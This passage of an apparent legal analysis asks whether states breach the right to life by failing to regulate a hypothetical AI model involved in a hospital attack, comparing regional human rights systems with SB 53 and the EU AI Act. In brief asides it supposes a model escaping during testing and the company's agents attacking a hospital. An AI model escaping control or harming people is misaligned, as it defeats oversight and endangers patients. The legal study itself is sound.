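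The question matters more in the Americas, where the fullest list of duties comes from the environment opinion. In that opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave some support for a wider reading. It observed that the duties of prevention in environmental law are similar to the general duty to prevent human rights violations (paragraph 133), and it drew the concept of due diligence from several fields, including the laws of war (paragraph 123). It also concluded, without mentioning the environment, that states must prevent activities on their territory from "affecting the rights of persons within or outside their territory" (paragraph 104(g)).

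State A would reply that the Court was answering a question about the environment, and that its reasons for paragraph 104 are about pollution. Both points are correct. The judges' broad wording does not rule out other uses, but that does not mean they approved them.

The duties therefore need separate treatment:

- **Regulation and supervision** carry over easily. The Court drew them from health care cases and later applied them to a fireworks factory.
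- **Assessment before the activity starts** probably carries over. In paragraph 164 the Court said that a state approving an assessment must consider the project's effects on human rights. If the developer left out the social effects, the state must analyse them itself. Effects on hospital patients would fit within that analysis.
- **Emergency planning** probably carries over too, since the reason for it is to limit deaths after prevention has failed.
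- **Notice to other states** is harder. The Court took it from treaties and rulings about shared waters and pollution, and AI has nothing similar.
- **The right to a healthy environment** does not help here, because a power cut is not in itself pollution.

In the African system, the families could rely on the broader rule from the Ogoniland case, which requires a study of the social effects of any major industrial development. They would have to argue that training and selling a model counts as industrial development.

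Panama's Supreme Court has shown how a court might use the assessment duty. In November 2023 it relied on the environment opinion to strike down a copper mining concession. Verfassungsblog's *From Awas Tingni to Advisory Opinion 32/25* (2026) recounts that the court objected to an out-of-date impact assessment and to the exclusion of the affected communities. An assessment of an AI model would go out of date much faster, because companies change their models after release. A single test in May might therefore reveal little about the model that took part in the attack in September.

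### What State A should have done

The families must name reasonable steps that A did not take. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act show that such steps are practical. The AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Duty | Measure for AI | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
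|---|---|---|---|
| Assess first | Independent test of dangerous abilities before release | Large developers assess catastrophic risk and publish summaries; no independent test required | Developers test models and reduce serious risks; no prior approval |
| Supervise | A regulator with technical staff and power to stop a release | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The Commission can test models, restrict or recall them, and fine companies |
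| Learn from incidents | Prompt reports to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Plan for emergencies | State plans for hospitals and power | Developers explain how they would respond | A separate EU law sets security rules for hospitals and energy companies |
| Warn other states | Notice to governments at risk | None | Reports may go to national authorities inside the EU |

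Neither law requires a licence. Under both, the developer does most of the assessment itself, whereas the Inter-American Court requires an independent body to carry out environmental assessments. A voluntary EU code of July 2025 comes closer to this standard, because companies that sign it agree to use outside evaluators in most cases.

The right to life also covers harm on a smaller scale than SB 53 does, since the family of one patient who dies can bring a human rights claim. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

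Druzin and colleagues criticise the AI Act for not directly addressing human extinction. They acknowledge that the Act requires people to be able to stop AI systems it classes as high-risk, but doubt this would work in practice. Since they wrote, the voluntary code has listed loss of control as one of the risks developers must assess. This is an improvement, but the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is open to dispute whether it covers a model that escapes during testing.

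If State A had copied SB 53, it would have a much better defence. The company would have had to publish its risk assessment, and its engineers would have had legal protection when they wrote to the ministry. But a good law does not excuse officials who ignore a specific warning. Brazil had rules on fireworks factories and still lost its case, because nobody inspected the one that exploded.

State A could also argue that it protected the targets instead of regulating the model. This is its strongest argument on measures, because hospital security would help against any attacker, whatever software they used. European judges in particular give governments a wide choice of means. The argument would work if A's hospital rules were demanding and inspectors enforced them. Here the rules were basic, and the ministry did not pass the laboratory's findings to the hospitals, though doing so would have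 cost almost nothing.

Proposals that a government has rejected can count against it too. Druzin and colleagues recall that California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Its sponsors wanted to reduce the risk from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", but the governor argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Such a veto does not breach the right to life, since a government may prefer another solution. But it shows that officials had considered the risk and had a measure available, so a court would ask what they did instead.

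### Would those measures have saved anyone?

The families do not have to prove that a test would have prevented the attack. In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a child abuse case, the European Court held that a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that "could have had a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. The Inter-American Court similarly asks whether the state had reasonable possibilities of avoiding the danger.

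Some invented figures show why the wording matters. Suppose a compulsory test had a 60 per cent chance of finding the weakness, and the company would have fixed it in 70 per cent of those cases. In the accident version, testing had a 42 per cent chance of preventing the attack. In the misuse version, if the criminals could have succeeded with another model half the time, the chance falls to 21 per cent. A civil court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would reject both claims, because neither figure reaches 50 per cent. Under the European test, a 42 per cent chance is surely a real prospect and a 21 per cent chance probably is.

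The argument that criminals would have used something else resembles one that governments make in climate cases, that their own emissions hardly matter. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court rejected this "drop in the ocean" argument and repeated the real prospect test. The comparison with climate change is imperfect, because every tonne of emissions that a country avoids reduces warming slightly, while a single careless developer elsewhere might supply criminals with everything they need. In the accident version the argument fails, since no rival's model would have made this company's agents attack a hospital.

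The families also have to show that the model was involved. The company holds the records, and A never required it to keep or report them. In *Velásquez*, the Inter-American Court held that a state cannot rely on claimants' failure to present evidence that they could not obtain without its cooperation. The families could argue that this rule also covers records that A should have made the company keep.

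In 2005 the Inuit Circumpolar Conference petitioned the Inter-American Commission over greenhouse gas emissions from the United States. The Commission rejected the petition for lack of evidence of a direct causal link, as Verfassungsblog explains. Causation is easier to prove in the hospital attack, which involves one company, one model and a few days of computer logs. In September 2025 fifteen young Americans filed a new climate petition against the United States. If the Commission accepts that petition, its handling of the case will show whether it has become more flexible on causation.

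### Lives saved, free expression and research

State A could say that it left the company alone because AI saves lives. Suppose the model helps doctors save ten patients a month, and a test would have delayed it by three months. Thirty patients would have died because of the delay. If the test would have cut the chance of an attack that kills 70 people from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, it would have saved 3.5 lives on average. On those figures, A was right not to wait. If the attack could kill 5,000 people, the test would have saved 250 lives on average, and A was wrong.

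This is therefore a serious argument against long delays to prevent small disasters. It is weaker than it looks in State A's case, because A could have let hospitals use the model for diagnosis while testers checked its hacking abilities. Rules on keeping records, reporting incidents and answering warnings would not have delayed anything.

A court would also look for evidence that officials had weighed the benefits against the danger. Ecuador lost the case about the isolated peoples of the Amazon partly because it could not show that it had considered the risks before granting permits. A government that had published such an assessment beforehand would deserve much more deference than one that weighed the benefits and risks only after people had died.

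Free expression is a bigger obstacle to licensing AI models in the Americas than in Europe. Article 13 of the American Convention forbids prior censorship, with a narrow exception for protecting children at public entertainments, and allows only penalties after publication. In 2001 the Inter-American Court applied that rule against Chile for banning the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could argue that a licence requirement is censorship of software. The European Convention has no such ban, although judges examine prior restraints strictly.

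No regional court has decided whether publishing model weights is expression. A state could reduce the risk of conflict with freedom of expression by regulating what a model can do, such as breaking into a power network, rather than the opinions it produces. It could also license companies to run powerful models on their own servers, which is closer to running an industrial plant than to publishing a book.

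Researchers have a separate claim under the right to science, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised in its climate opinion as including access to the benefits of technology and the chance to contribute to scientific work. Rules that covered every university laboratory would interfere with that right more than a small gain in safety could justify. SB 53 avoids most of this problem because it applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

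State A's last objection is that the company could move to another country and take the risk with it. That may well be true, and it is a good reason for states to act together. The Court also said in the climate opinion that the duty to cooperate is especially relevant wherever countries face problems that need collective solutions, which are not limited to pollution. State A could point to serious efforts to negotiate common rules as part of its due diligence, but those efforts would not excuse its failure to respond to its own laboratory.

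### The victims in State B

The families of the 22 people who died in State B could use the same evidence of knowledge and point to the same missing tests, but they would have difficulty establishing jurisdiction.

In the Inter-American system, the families would rely on A's control over the activity, since the company trained and ran the model in A and A had the authority to regulate it. But the power cut is not environmental damage, so they would need the Court to extend its 2017 test. They would cite the general wording of paragraph 104 and argue that B is as helpless against the attack as it would be against a chemical leak from A.

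The accident version supports this extension better, because no one else's decision comes between the company's servers and the harm at the hospital. In the misuse version, A would argue that the criminals caused the deaths. The families could cite the firearms opinion in reply, though it left open the question of jurisdiction over foreign victims.

The families also have their own allegation, that A never warned B. If the environment opinion's duty to notify neighbours applied to AI, it would have arisen in March, when A learned that the model could break into hospital systems. B could then have repaired the software. A confidential warning would have been enough, so A could not excuse its silence by arguing that publicity would have helped the attackers. States owe this duty to each other, so the families would have to use A's failure to warn as evidence that it did not exercise due diligence.

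Under the African Charter, the families in B would rely on paragraph 14 of General Comment 3. A controls the company, so their claim in the accident version is fairly strong if the company counts as a "perpetrator". In the misuse version the obvious perpetrators are criminals who may live anywhere, so the families would argue instead that A could reasonably foresee the deaths. A would reply that it licenses nothing, so no conduct of its own led to the deaths. A court should reject this defence because it would put a state without rules in a better position than one with bad rules, but no African ruling settles the point.

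The European Court would almost certainly dismiss the claim against A, since A did not control the victims or the place where they died. Two smaller claims might survive. One would concern any criminal investigation that A opened. The other would concern A's courts, because A would owe the families a fair hearing if they sued the company there. The European Court accepted this duty in 2006 in *Markovic and Others v. Italy*, after relatives of people killed in the bombing of a Belgrade television station had sued in Italy, but the relatives lost because the Court found that they had received a fair hearing.

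The families in B could also sue their own government for leaving its hospitals exposed. B had received the same general reports as A, but not the laboratory's warning, so it could more easily argue that it lacked the required knowledge of the risk. In the European system, this might be the families' only claim about the failure to prevent the deaths.

### The likely results

No court has decided a case like this one, so the results below are predictions.

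| System | Families in A | Weakest link | Families in B, against A | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-American | Breach likely | Showing which AI rules the Convention required | Arguable in the accident version, harder for misuse | Extending the 2017 test beyond environmental damage |
| African | Breach likely | Few rulings on private hazards, and no ban like the one on toxic waste | Arguable in the accident version, harder for misuse | What the "certain obligations to protect" require |
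| European | Breach likely | Whether releasing a model is a dangerous activity | Likely to fail | Jurisdiction |

The weakest point in the case of State A's families in the Americas is that A has no rules to apply, whereas Brazil, in the fireworks case, had failed to apply its own. The judges would have to hold that the right to life required A to have rules, and they could not take the content of those rules from a treaty on AI. They would probably avoid drafting a code, but they could hold that after March, A had at least to examine the model, warn the hospitals and be able to stop the release. That would be enough to find a breach, and they could order the wider reforms as remedies.

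Without the March and April warnings, the prediction for families in A would change from "breach likely" to "arguable" in all three systems. A would say that it had only general reports, some of which stressed how much AI still could not do. The families would then have to win on A's lack of rules alone. That claim would still be reasonable, because all three systems expect states to look for serious dangers, not just wait for reports of them.

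The ministry had a specific warning only because a state laboratory happened to test the model. If warnings alone decided the case, a government could improve its legal position by closing the laboratory. The families should therefore plead the lack of testing rules first and the unanswered letters second, even though the letters are more shocking.
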